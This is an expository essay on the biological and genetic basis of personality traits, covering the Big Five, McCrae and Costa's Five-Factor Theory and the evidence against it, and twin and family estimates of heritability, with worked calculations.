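# The biological and genetic basis of personality traits, and whether trait realism depends on it

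## What a personality trait is said to be

A personality trait is a lasting way in which people differ in how they tend to think, feel and act. Talkativeness and punctuality are traits, but a bad mood is not, because it passes, and nor is the capacity for language, because nearly everyone has it. Psychologists mostly measure traits with questionnaires, in which people rate themselves or someone they know, and usually report the results on five broad dimensions called the Big Five. Extraversion includes being sociable, talkative, energetic and cheerful. Agreeableness ranges from hostility at the low end to sympathy and trust at the high end. Conscientiousness includes being thorough, organised and hard-working. People high in neuroticism are prone to many kinds of distress, and people high in openness to experience have wide interests, a taste for art and a need for variety.

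The Big Five summarise which traits tend to go together in a population, and a psychologist can use them without any view on where traits come from. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who did much to establish the five dimensions, also proposed an explanation, Five-Factor Theory, in which traits are "basic tendencies" rooted in biology. The Big Five could be a sound description even if this explanation is wrong.

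### From trait words to five dimensions

The Big Five began with a list of some 4,500 English trait words that Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert picked out of a dictionary in 1936. Such lists are based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that speakers of a language will eventually coin a word for any difference between people that matters to them. McCrae and John describe what followed in *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications*. Raymond Cattell sorted the words into clusters of synonyms and turned the clusters into rating scales. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed observers' ratings on 35 of those scales in eight samples and repeatedly found the same five factors.

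Factor analysis, the method they used, accounts for many correlations with a few unobserved variables, the factors. Suppose acquaintances rate a thousand people on how talkative, sociable, energetic and thorough they are. Say that talkative correlates 0.56 with sociable and 0.48 with energetic, that sociable correlates 0.42 with energetic, and that thorough correlates with none of the three. (These numbers are invented, and real ones are messier.) The analyst supposes that each rating combines a person's standing on a shared factor with a remainder peculiar to that word:

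rating = loading × factor + remainder

If the ratings and the factor are on a standard scale, and the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, then the correlation between two words is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are enough to work out the loadings. For "talkative", 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for "sociable" and 0.6 for "energetic". A single factor, which one might label extraversion, accounts for all three correlations. "Thorough" would load on a different factor, along with words like "organised" and "diligent". The principle is the same with hundreds of words, except that a word may load on more than one factor. "Hostile", for instance, loads positively on neuroticism and negatively on agreeableness.

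The analyst has to choose how many factors to keep. McCrae and Costa tried different numbers on 80 pairs of adjectives, using one sample of self-reports and another of peer ratings, and the factors from the two samples matched only when they extracted five. The analyst also has to choose where to draw the axes, since rotating them doesn't change how well they fit the correlations. For this reason, researchers have disagreed about what extraversion is. Lewis Goldberg and Jerry Wiggins line it up with dominance, while McCrae and Costa put it about midway between dominance and warmth. The correlations alone can't show which set of axes is right, so anyone who wants to treat a factor as a thing inside people has to give some other reason for choosing one.

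A more basic worry is that the factors might reflect the language rather than the people. "Warm" and "gregarious" overlap in meaning, so raters who apply one word may apply the other for that reason alone. McCrae and John reply that similar factors turn up in very different languages, and that scores on the five dimensions predict outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as divorce and job performance. The reply about languages is weaker, because much of the early evidence came from translating the same English-derived scales into German, Japanese or Chinese, which is an easier test than starting from each language's own vocabulary. When researchers did start from the native vocabulary, the German factors matched the English ones almost perfectly, but the five Chinese factors did not match them one-to-one. The predictions are stronger evidence, and they make it unlikely that trait ratings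 reflect only habits of speech.

### What a score says about one person

A trait score is a person's position relative to other people. If Anna scores high on extraversion, she (or whoever rated her) agreed with more of the extraverted statements, or agreed more strongly, than most people do. Her score helps us compare her with others and predict how she will behave on average, but we learn little from it about how her personality is organized.

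One reason is that different people can reach the same score in different ways. Someone energetic but aloof can get the same middling extraversion score as someone lethargic but friendly. Another reason, which McCrae and John note in their first footnote, is that the five dimensions describe how traits vary together across people, not how anything is organised within a person. Their discussion of bipolar disorder shows how much these patterns can differ. A patient with the disorder looks extraverted when manic and introverted when depressed, so within that patient depression and extraversion are opposite ends of a single scale. Across the population, though, proneness to depression goes with neuroticism, a separate factor from extraversion. McCrae and John admit that it is hard to see how one brain mechanism could produce both patterns.

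Toomela (2025), in *If Gordon Allport was right*, takes the complaint much further, using two extraversion items from the NEO-PI-R, the questionnaire most closely tied to Five-Factor Theory. Respondents rate their agreement with two statements, that they get little pleasure from chatting with people and that they really enjoy talking to them, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses the first item before adding the two. Someone who is neutral on both scores 4 (2 + 2), and so does someone who contradicts himself by strongly agreeing with both (0 + 4). To catch such cases, Toomela counts each answer, after reversal, as +1, 0 or −1, then divides the absolute value of the sum by the number of non-neutral answers. The result is 1 for someone who always leans the same way and 0 for someone whose answers cancel out.

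Toomela found a good deal of inconsistency in two samples, of 870 and 1,423 people. Careless answering could produce this, and so could a habit of agreeing with whatever an item says. Toomela argues that the inconsistency was systematic, because it varied with whether an item mentioned a particular situation and with how the respondents tended to organise verbal concepts. This is a decent argument against carelessness but a weaker one against a habit of agreeing, which might well vary with schooling too. He accepts that such questionnaires predict job success and similar outcomes better than chance, but he disputes the inference from a score to a fixed amount of something that the person has.

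### Three meanings of "trait"

Suppose everyone who knows Anna calls her sociable. They might mean that she has done a lot of sociable things, that she is ready to do them when she gets the chance, or that something in her makes her do them. Psychologists have used "trait" in all of these ways, often without saying which.

Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, treated a trait word as a summary of past behaviour. In their example, "Mary is arrogant" means that over some period she performed many arrogant acts compared with the norm. To identify the acts that belong to a trait, they asked students to think of people who had it and list things those people had done, then had judges rate how good an example each act was. The judges rated introducing oneself to new coworkers without hesitation as a central gregarious act, and going to the football game as a marginal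 one. The 42 judges of gregariousness agreed only modestly with one another (an average correlation of 0.31), though their pooled ratings were highly reliable. On this view, Anna is sociable if her tally of such acts is high. The tally is a fair basis for predicting her behaviour, as a driver's record is for predicting accidents, but it doesn't explain what she does. "She came to the party because she is sociable" would mean only that she came to the party and has done a lot of that kind of thing.

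A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example is a glass, which is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The philosopher William Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, analysed many trait words this way. On his account, sociable people take opportunities for social contact when they arise, and do so often relative to other people. If Anna spends the winter alone in a weather station, she performs no sociable acts, but she is as sociable as before in Alston's sense because she would still talk at length to any visitor.

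Alston contrasts sociability, which is a readiness to act in certain ways, with needs and desires, which can be strong and hardly ever show. A man may badly want close relationships but avoid people because he fears they will reject him. We can say without contradiction that he has a strong need for company, but not that he is very sociable.

Allport, whose list of words led to the Big Five, thought of a trait as an inner cause. In his half of Allport and Murray's *Personality*, a pair of encyclopedia articles, he defined it as a "neuropsychic structure" that makes many different stimuli count as the same for the person, and that sets off and guides behaviour with a consistent meaning. If Anna has such a structure, a dinner party, a long queue and a shared train compartment all strike her as a chance for company, and she treats them accordingly. Allport wrote that all such dispositions "cause"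 behaviour, and the quotation marks are his.

His position was less biological than the word "neuropsychic" suggests. In *Concepts of Trait and Personality* (1927) he had already argued that a trait works independently of its origins, and that psychologists know it "not by its cause, but by what it causes". He also thought that the real units of personality were peculiar to each individual, and that "common traits", the dimensions on which everyone has a score, were rough approximations useful for comparing people. On this view, Anna's extraversion score is a convenience, even if something specific in her nervous system does lead her to seek company.

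The word "disposition" has three meanings here. Buss and Craik use it for their summaries, Allport uses it for his inner structures, and philosophers use it for the readiness alone.

### Fragility and its ground

A glass is fragile because of a property of the material it is made of. Philosophers call this property the ground, or causal basis, of the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a definition from Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, in which the ground is the property that, together with the trigger (the blow), is enough to cause the response (the breaking). Buss and Craik use a table to compare the glass with a person. Brittleness corresponds to a trait such as dominance, shattering to taking charge after an accident, and the glass's molecular structure to "genes, roles". Social roles are not biological, so a causal account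 of behaviour need not be purely biological.

The simplest analysis of a disposition is a conditional, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, but this fails in two kinds of case. A glass in good packing material is still fragile, though it would survive the blow. A tough styrofoam dish is not fragile, even if a man who hates styrofoam is standing nearby, ready to tear it apart when he hears someone strike it. Similarly, Anna is still sociable at a silent retreat, where she doesn't talk to anyone. A shy salesman who chats to every customer because he works on commission is more like the dish, since his behavior depends on something else in the situation. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose asking instead whether the thing would respond in a suitable proportion of all the situations in which the trigger occurs. This suits traits rather well, because it explains how one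 person can be more sociable than another, but nobody has a good way to count or weight the situations.

Things with different grounds can have the same disposition. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Some objects are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Personality traits might be multiply realised too. Anna might be sociable because she loves company, while her brother might be equally sociable because he can't bear to be alone.

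Trait realism is the view that traits are real features of persons that help to cause behaviour, rather than only summaries of it. McCrae and John adopt it outright when they treat traits as "real entities", and David Funder defends a version in *Global Traits* (1991), arguing that broad traits offer legitimate, if incomplete, explanations of what people do. Buss and Craik reject it. The success of trait scores at predicting behaviour can't settle the dispute, since a tally of past acts should also predict future acts. Alston's account falls somewhere in between. He thinks that ascribing a disposition to someone includes the claim that something fairly stable in their constitution is responsible for the pattern of behaviour, without specifying what. Philosophers dispute whether every disposition needs such a ground.

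McCrae and Costa hold that personality traits have a biological basis. The usual evidence is heritability, the share of the differences in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Whether trait realism requires a biological basis is a separate question, and it matters beyond psychology. An AI chatbot can be recognisably patient or agreeable across many conversations, yet it has no genes or nervous system. If realism about human traits depends on a presumed biological mechanism, it is unclear whether the chatbot's dispositions alone can settle what character it has, or whether it could give the same answers as an agreeable person and still lack the trait.

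## Five-Factor Theory: traits as biologically based tendencies

McCrae and Costa developed Five-Factor Theory in the 1990s to explain why adults' personalities seem to change so little. Psychologists had followed people for decades, through marriages, divorces, illnesses and changes of career, and found that their standing on the Big Five stayed much the same. Other research suggested that genes contribute to every trait, and that growing up in the same home does little to make people alike. McCrae and Costa concluded that traits must be different in kind from habits and beliefs, which change with experience.

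The theory consists of a diagram of the personality system and sixteen postulates about how it works. Most of the postulates are uncontroversial. For instance, nobody denies that people have a self-concept. Only one postulate mentions the five dimensions, so the others could be true even if psychologists settled on three or seven dimensions. The main dispute is over the postulates about where traits come from and how they develop.

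### The parts of the system

The diagram starts from biological bases, which include genes and brain structures. In *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, McCrae and Costa (2008) also count disease, malnutrition and hormone exposure in the womb, so a biological influence in their sense need not be genetic.

Biological bases give rise to basic tendencies, which include traits, intelligence and musical ability. A basic tendency is an inner potential that nobody can observe directly, even in themselves. Anna has to infer her extraversion from what she does and feels, as her friends do, although she has more evidence. So a trait in this theory is neither the tally of acts that Buss and Craik had in mind nor a plan, skill or desire that leads to such acts.

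Characteristic adaptations include plans, skills, desires, habits, attitudes, roles and relationships. People acquire them as their traits interact with their circumstances. A man may speak Hindi because he was born with the capacity for language and grew up in India. In the same way, McCrae and Costa suggest, a woman may smile at strangers because she was born agreeable and grew up in America, where people do that. A person's self-concept is also a characteristic adaptation, though it has its own box in the diagram. The remaining parts are external influences, which range from cultural norms to the immediate situation, and the objective biography, which is everything the person does and experiences.

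Arrows between the parts show what can affect what. Basic tendencies and external influences together produce characteristic adaptations, which combine with the situation to produce behaviour. Some arrows run backwards, because people learn who they are partly by watching what they do, and they choose and alter their surroundings. But no arrow runs to basic tendencies from experience, behaviour or the self-concept. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, restate the rule for culture: a culture and its members' characteristic adaptations can shape each other, but a culture can't shape its members' basic tendencies.

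Because traits affect behaviour only through adaptations, the same trait can produce very different behaviour in different cultures. Women in Saudi Arabia did not speak to men outside their close family, so McCrae and Costa expected extraverted women there to be especially talkative among their female friends. An observer who counted conversations with strangers would miss their extraversion.

### From low openness to a need for closure

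The need for closure is a tendency to seize on the first credible answer to a question and then stick to it. People with a strong need for closure tend to score low on openness. McCrae and Costa use it to show how a trait might develop into a way of thinking.

Imagine a man called Tom who has little appetite for novelty. His low openness is the basic tendency, and whatever in his genes and brain causes it is the biological basis. As he grows up, he comes to prefer a simple, familiar world and traditional answers he can adopt without much thought. These preferences are characteristic adaptations, and they depend partly on where he lives, since another town would have other traditions. He starts to think of himself as conservative and down-to-earth, which becomes part of his self-concept. He then looks for friends and a wife who won't challenge his beliefs, which changes the external influences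 on him. When he sits on a committee that has to choose a builder, he votes for the first sound bid and refuses to reopen the question, and that vote is part of his objective biography.

According to the theory, Tom's friends and marriage make his habits harder to change but don't make him less open, and a more adventurous wife wouldn't make him more open. She might get him to eat Thai food and take holidays in Peru, but these would be new adaptations, and he would still have little appetite for novelty.

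McCrae and Costa say only that such paths are easy to imagine. The correlation between low openness and the need for closure fits their account, but it would also appear if a narrow upbringing had produced both. To prefer their account, we need evidence that a person's surroundings don't affect openness.

### Two postulates and their revisions

McCrae and Costa originally stated in their postulate on development (1c) that traits "reach mature form in adulthood; thereafter they are stable". "Stable" can refer to a group's average score or to people's rank order within the group. Suppose three people score 60, 50 and 40 on extraversion at age 30, and 55, 45 and 35 at age 70. Their average has fallen, which is mean-level change, but their rank order is perfectly stable.

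Neither kind of stability was complete. In 1992 McCrae and Costa estimated that about three-fifths of the differences between people were stable over the whole of adult life, and they later raised this to perhaps four-fifths after allowing for measurement error. Studies also showed that the averages on all five dimensions keep changing after the age of 30, though very gradually. McCrae and Costa therefore rewrote the postulate to say that traits develop through "intrinsic maturation", mostly in the first third of life but continuing throughout life, and through other biological processes that alter the basis of traits. They explained that their main point was that development is caused by biological maturation and not life experience. Toomela points out that the theory also restricts development to quantitative change, so a person can move up or down a dimension, but the trait doesn't become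 a different kind of thing.

The theory was inspired by the observation that people stay the same, and was meant to explain it. The revision makes the theory more accurate but weakens its link to that observation, because the theory now allows a good deal of change, provided that the change comes from biology.

McCrae and Costa similarly revised Postulate 1b, on the origin of traits. They had held that traits are endogenous, arising from within, and that the environment plays no part in setting their level. This did not fit the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose personality changed dramatically when an iron rod passed through his brain. Psychiatric drugs can also alter trait scores, as can psychotherapy when it cures depression. The revised postulate allows outside events to alter traits if those events affect the traits' biological bases. McCrae and Costa added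 an arrow to the diagram for this route, dashed because the route lies outside personality proper.

The therapy case makes it unclear what the revised postulate rules out. Therapy consists largely of conversation, and McCrae and Costa allow it because they regard depression as a disease of the brain. But anything people learn presumably leaves some trace in the brain. If any such trace counts as a change in the biological bases, then a new job or a move to a new country would qualify whenever it changed someone's traits, and no finding could contradict 1b.

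To avoid this, defenders of the theory have to say in advance which influences are biological. Allik and colleagues do so to some extent. They predict that acculturation, or adopting the ways of a new country, has no effect on trait levels. They would test this by comparing recent immigrants with long-settled ones of the same age and sex, in a sample large enough to detect an effect that explained only 1 per cent of the variation in scores. They also predict that countries where many people smoke will be higher in neuroticism and lower in conscientiousness, because culture can change personality through substances that act on the brain.

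The acculturation prediction makes 1b refutable, at least for one important kind of experience. The smoking prediction is less useful. Allik and colleagues note that neuroticism disposes people to smoke, so a country's smoking rate could correlate with its average neuroticism even if tobacco had no effect on personality.

### The evidence that traits resist experience

McCrae and Costa's main evidence is still rank-order stability, which researchers have found over periods of up to 40 years in both self-reports and observer ratings. Someone who is more curious and artistically sensitive than most people at 30 is likely to be so at 80. But we would see the same stability if people's surroundings also helped to keep their traits stable. Many people keep the same occupation, spouse and friends for decades, and according to Five-Factor Theory they choose surroundings that suit them.

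The evidence on upbringing is harder to explain on an environmental account. Studies of twins and families mostly find that the shared home has little or no effect on adult traits, although generations of psychologists supposed that parents form their children's characters. McCrae and Costa allow for an exception in extreme cases. That leaves the experiences siblings don't share, such as having different friends or teachers, but ambitious attempts to identify which of these matter have largely failed. McCrae and Costa count this failure in their favour, though they call their position "radical" and write that it rests mostly on "a conspicuous lack of compelling evidence" for environmental effects. How much weight that lack deserves depends on how well researchers have looked, and much of the research on life events has used weak designs.

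The cross-cultural studies tested the theory more directly, because they could easily have contradicted it. If traits reflect only biology, and all humans share a genome, then the same traits should go together everywhere. In 1996, at least one reviewer of McCrae and Costa's questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, predicted instead that other cultures would produce different models, which were unlikely to have five factors or any factor resembling the American ones. Psychologists then translated the questionnaire into more than 40 languages. In a study of 50 cultures, in which people rated someone they knew, the same five factors appeared.

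Allik and colleagues report, however, that the five-factor structure comes out only weakly in many African samples. They attribute this to small samples, since the American structure appeared clearly when researchers pooled the data from five sub-Saharan countries. In one hunter-gatherer society, fewer than five factors were enough to describe people's self-reports. Allik and colleagues suggest that the respondents' inexperience with questionnaires may explain this, but they regard the question as open until informed observers have rated people in such societies. McCrae and Costa mention that something like the five factors can be glimpsed in chimpanzees. If so, part of the structure may be older than human culture.

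This evidence supports a biological origin for the structure of traits, although problems that people everywhere face, such as finding allies and doing their share of the work, might also contribute to it. The evidence bears much less on postulate 1b, which concerns a particular person's level of a trait. Muscular strength varies along the same dimension in every country, yet exercise makes people stronger. Experience might likewise change people's levels on five dimensions that are the same everywhere.

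Comparisons of trait levels between countries have a similar limitation. Allik and colleagues describe data from 76 samples in 62 countries, on a scale where the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 10 among Americans. The national averages had a standard deviation of only about 3.5. If culture formed personality by itself, we would expect large differences between countries and small ones within them, but the reverse is true. However, two people in the same country may have had very different lives, so the differences within countries need not be biological.

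Age differences bear more closely on the postulate about development. Older people tend to score lower than younger ones on neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. McCrae and Costa compared Americans with Chinese people born in the same years, many of whom had lived through the Cultural Revolution, and found very similar patterns of age differences. Later studies found much the same in countries as different as Zimbabwe and Estonia. Historical events can't easily explain these similarities, because the countries' histories have so little in common.

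Brent Roberts and his colleagues offer a rival explanation, starting from the observation that adults everywhere have to find partners, raise children and hold down work. According to their social investment theory, societies therefore encourage agreeableness and conscientiousness in adults, and people change as they commit themselves to adult roles. McCrae and Costa accept that this could also produce the common pattern, but object that people who become parents don't become more conscientious than those who remain childless. Defenders of the theory reply that change depends on a person's psychological investment in a role, which can come without occupying it. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't just compare people who have the role with people who don't.

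McCrae and Costa proposed testing whether people mature sooner in countries where they take on responsibilities earlier. Allik and colleagues summarise two multinational studies that have since compared age groups across countries. In the first, where people start work early, age differences in neuroticism and conscientiousness matched the predictions of social investment theory, but early marriage made no difference. The second covered ages 12 to 21 and looked at early marriage, teenage births, the length of compulsory schooling and national income. None of the predicted effects came close to statistical significance. These results don't strongly favour either theory. Because both studies compared different people at one time, they can't show whether individuals change when they start a job.

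### Jobs, divorces and new countries

Studies that follow the same people through particular events should be more informative. When McCrae and Costa reviewed the early ones, they found reasons to doubt nearly all of them. One study linked experiences at work to personality changes between the ages of 18 and 26, but it measured the work at 26, so the changes might have come first. Another found that women who divorced became less dominant, but Costa and his colleagues found that they became more extraverted. These results are hard to reconcile because dominance is closely related to extraversion. Jean Twenge had reported large increases in extraversion across generations of American students, but a study that followed nearly 2,000 adults over 15 years did not reproduce her cohort effects.

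These replies were reasonable at the time, but the literature has since grown. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compared four reviews of this literature and found no effect that all four had identified, but five that appeared in three of them. People became more conscientious and less neurotic after entering working life, more open and more agreeable after a divorce, and more extraverted after starting a new relationship. The most recent review, which analysed seven large panels with 196,256 people in total, found only small effects.

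The finding on work is the hardest to reconcile with Five-Factor Theory, because it has recurred and social investment theory predicts it. But it isn't decisive, because most people start work at the age when neuroticism is falling and conscientiousness is rising anyway. Researchers who don't control for age, or who have no comparison group, can therefore mistake maturation for an effect of the job. In one of the reviews, two-thirds of the studies lacked a comparison group of people who had not gone through the event.

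Oeltjen and Kandler think the evidence as a whole counts against pure maturation, since people differ in how they change, and the timing of change varies across cultures with the timing of major transitions. The differences between people are weak evidence against it, because a biological programme could run at different speeds in different people, as puberty does. The differences in timing between cultures are more of a problem for McCrae and Costa.

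Another of their replies is that most studies ask people to rate themselves, so a change in scores might reflect a new self-concept, which is only an adaptation. A new employee may come to see herself as reliable without having become any more so. Oeltjen and Kandler agree that this is a serious weakness. All 89 samples in one of the reviews used only self-reports. Oeltjen and Kandler followed 623 people through three assessments two years apart and collected ratings from up to three acquaintances of each participant. They found several effects, but these depended on age, sex, how the person had experienced the event, how long ago it had happened and who did the rating. This may explain why earlier studies disagree. But testing so many combinations in a sample of this size is likely to produce some effects by chance, so the results need replication.

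Allik and colleagues' duality principle is a more general version of the measurement reply. A questionnaire answer reflects both a trait and an acquired adaptation, just as a vocabulary score reflects both an ability to learn words and the words the person has learned. During the COVID-19 pandemic, fewer people could truthfully agree that they often went to large parties, but this is little evidence that they had become introverts.

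Allik and colleagues also say what a real change in a trait would look like, so their argument needn't let defenders of the theory dismiss every unwelcome result. A real change should show up across many different items, and most strongly in those that best reflect the trait. For example, a fall in extraversion would affect how much people enjoyed phone calls and family dinners as well as how often they went to parties.

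Allik and colleagues apply this test rather generously to their own view in the case of prison officers. After four years in the job, the officers had become slightly less agreeable and less conscientious than a comparison group, but only on some facets, the narrower traits that make up each dimension. The researchers conclude that the broad traits probably had not changed. Even if they are right, this doesn't reconcile the finding with postulate 1b, because McCrae and Costa treat facets as basic tendencies too. The same problem arises with a study in which Angelina Sutin and Costa himself linked hazardous and physically demanding work to a decline over ten years in trust, a facet of agreeableness. Unless the scores fell for some other reason, experience at work can alter a basic tendency.

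Migration is a better test, because the change in surroundings is large and lasting. McCrae and several colleagues compared students of Chinese ancestry in Canada and found that those born there were more open and extraverted than recent arrivals from Hong Kong, and higher on several facets of agreeableness. Each difference was in the direction of Canadians of European descent. Ratings by peers showed the same pattern, so the usual objection to self-reports doesn't apply. McCrae and Costa called this important evidence against their theory and said they would have to modify the theory if the finding held up.

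Attempts to repeat it have given mixed results. In one study, second-generation Asian Americans scored between first-generation Asian Americans and European Americans on extraversion and openness. In another, Vietnamese immigrants in North Carolina who had come to the United States young were more open than those who had come when older, but in California they were less open. Allik and colleagues offer the fallback hypothesis that acculturation affects only extraversion and openness. If this is correct, postulate 1b is false for two of the five dimensions.

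If any of the five dimensions responds to culture, openness is the most likely to. Students who spend time abroad show small increases in openness, extraversion and agreeableness, but only a faint effect on openness remained in a five-year follow-up. After German reunification, East Germans scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than West Germans on openness, and no differently on the other four dimensions. Four decades of communist rule therefore did little to change personality. Even the gap in openness may not be an effect of communism, since more open East Germans may have been more likely to leave.

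The largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), measured how much traits change, whatever the cause. It combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants, and traced average scores from adolescence to old age. The Big Five changed about as much as life satisfaction, self-rated health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The 887 Americans surveyed about their expectations thought the Big Five would change less than nearly everything else they rated.

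This refutes the original version of postulate 1c but not the revised version, since McCrae and Costa can attribute the whole trajectory to maturation. Wright and colleagues measured averages, so their results don't affect the evidence on rank order. The results do undermine the common inference that if a trait's average stays fairly steady, experience can't affect individuals. People's satisfaction with life surely responds to what happens to them, yet its average changes no more over a lifetime than the averages of the Big Five do.

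### The missing mechanisms

Five-Factor Theory bases traits in biology but gives almost no biological detail. McCrae and Costa write that the precise mechanisms, whether in development, brain anatomy or physiology, are "not yet specified". They would like each of the five dimensions to have its own subtheory, tracing a path from genes through brain structures to the habits and interests that go with the trait. But in 2008 they thought such theories might be premature. The psychiatrist Robert Cloninger's theory was a cautionary example. It tied personality to particular brain chemicals, and early genetic findings seemed to support it, but other researchers failed to replicate them.

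The theory doesn't explain why there are five dimensions either. McCrae and Costa take the number as given, just as relativity takes the speed of light as given. They discuss several evolutionary explanations for the differences between people and find none compelling. For example, agreeable people may do well until they become so common that a few antagonistic people can exploit them, which would keep both types in the population. But the same differences might be genetic noise with no effect on survival.

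McCrae and Sutin (2018), in *A Five‐Factor Theory Perspective on Causal Analysis*, describe the theory as a "broad but largely blank template" for research on causes. They divide this research into three questions: how biology produces trait levels, how traits and surroundings produce adaptations, and how a person's characteristics combine with a situation to produce behaviour.

Practical and ethical limits make it hard to find out what changes traits, since researchers cannot randomly assign people to brain injuries or childhood malnutrition. Adaptations are hard to explain because people can acquire the same one in many ways. One man may be punctual because he is conscientious and another because he once lost a job by being late, so punctuality has no single cause.

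McCrae and Costa's own discussion of Admiral Nelson shows how hard it is to explain particular behaviour by traits. Nelson spent months defending the corrupt court of Naples against a democratic revolt. They attribute this to his sense of duty, his independent judgement and his vanity, since the court flattered him and made him a duke. But they admit that, with the same sense of duty and independence, he might equally well have backed the rebels and won them over to the English side. They call this kind of interpretation a "somewhat speculative art".

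McCrae and Sutin expect a causal understanding of the whole system to take a very long time. Meanwhile, they recommend looking for practical causes, meaning whatever helps people with a given set of traits adapt well. Psychologists can do this without knowing how the brain produces those traits.

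## How twin, family and adoption studies estimate heritability

Much of McCrae and Costa's case for a biological basis comes from studies of relatives. If genetic differences contribute to differences in extraversion, people who share more genes should be more alike in extraversion. But relatives often share surroundings too. Researchers compare twins, ordinary families and adoptive families to separate the effects of genes from those of surroundings, and they report the genetic contribution as a heritability.

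### A ratio of variances

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much people differ. In the simplest model, a trait's variance is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and heritability is the genetic part divided by the total:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Suppose extraversion scores have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 40 of it. Heritability is then 0.40. If people's surroundings became more alike, so that the environmental variance fell from 60 to 20, heritability would rise to 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, although nobody's genes had changed.

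Some genetic effects are additive, meaning that a DNA variant raises or lowers the trait by the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. Others are non-additive and depend on the combination of variants. Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017), in *Heritability of Personality*, explain that children inherit single variants from each parent rather than whole combinations, so only additive effects pass from parent to child. Narrow-sense heritability includes only additive effects, while broad-sense heritability includes both kinds. Identical twins share the combinations as well as the variants, so they can be more than twice as alike as a parent and child.

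### From twin correlations to heritability

A classical twin study compares identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the variants that differ between people. Both kinds of twin grow up together. Researchers work out how closely one twin's score correlates with the other's, separately for each kind. If all genetic effects are additive, and a shared home makes both kinds of twin alike to the same degree, then:

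rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Here rMZ is the correlation for identical (monozygotic) twins, rDZ is the correlation for fraternal (dizygotic) twins, h² is heritability and c² is the shared environment, meaning influences that make people from the same home more alike. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half the heritability, and the rest follows:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

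remainder = 1 − rMZ

The remaining variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ despite having the same genes and the same home. It includes the effects of separate friends, illnesses and accidents, and any error in the questionnaire.

Correlations of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins are close to the usual results for personality. They give a heritability of 2 × (0.45 − 0.20), or 0.50, and a remainder of 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. The estimate for the shared environment is 2 × 0.20 − 0.45, or −0.05, which is impossible because a share of variance can't be negative. In a small sample this could be due to chance. But personality researchers repeatedly find that the correlation for identical twins is more than twice that for fraternal twins, so either genes have non-additive effects or one of the method's assumptions is wrong.

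Fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the non-additive effects, because both twins have to inherit both halves of a combination, and the chance is a half for each. If we drop the shared environment and split the genetic part into additive (a²) and non-additive (d²) effects, the equations become:

rMZ = a² + d²

rDZ = ½a² + ¼d²

Multiplying the second equation by four and subtracting the first gives a² = 4rDZ − rMZ, which is 0.80 − 0.45, or 0.35. That leaves 0.10 for d², so broad-sense heritability is 0.45. The formula 2(rMZ − rDZ) gives 0.50 because it counts the non-additive part one and a half times. In *How to estimate heritability*, Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) call the model with a shared environment ACE and the one with non-additive effects ADE.

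Researchers have to choose between these models because two correlations aren't enough to estimate both c² and d². Suppose the shared environment accounts for 0.05 of the variance, additive effects for 0.20 and non-additive effects for 0.20. The correlations would again be 0.45 and 0.20. A twin study alone therefore can't rule out a modest effect of the shared environment, because non-additive effects can mask it.

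### Twins, parents and adopted children

An earlier meta-analysis, *Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015), found 134 studies and, after exclusions, pooled 62 independent effect sizes from more than 100,000 people who had rated their own personalities. The average heritability was 0.40, and correcting for possible publication bias did not change the conclusion. Heritability did not differ significantly between men and women, or between studies that used the Big Five and those that used a rival set of traits.

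Heritability estimates varied with study design, averaging 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Bratko and his colleagues later returned to the same literature and averaged the correlations for each kind of relative.

| Relatives | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Identical twins raised apart | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
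| Fraternal twins raised together | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Fraternal twins raised apart | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Mother and child | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Father and child | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 |

Twins who grew up apart are almost as alike as twins who grew up together, which suggests that the home has little effect. However, the estimate for identical twins raised apart comes from just 177 pairs in three studies, whose results ranged from 0.28 to 0.56. Felson (2014), in *What can we learn from twin studies?*, adds that the best-known American study recruited twins through advertisements, and that many of them had already met. Twins who felt alike may have been keener to volunteer.

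Doubling the correlation between parent and child gives a heritability of about 0.27, half the 0.54 from the twin formula. Bratko and colleagues think non-additive effects are the most relevant explanation, since twins share them and parents don't pass them on. These effects explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. A model with additive and non-additive effects, applied to the identical and fraternal twin correlations of 0.47 and 0.20, gives an additive heritability of 0.33. A parent and child should then correlate at about 0.17, which is still a little higher than researchers have found. The remaining difference may arise because different genes matter at different ages, which would make a parent and child less alike than twins of the same age, or because twin studies overstate the genetic part.

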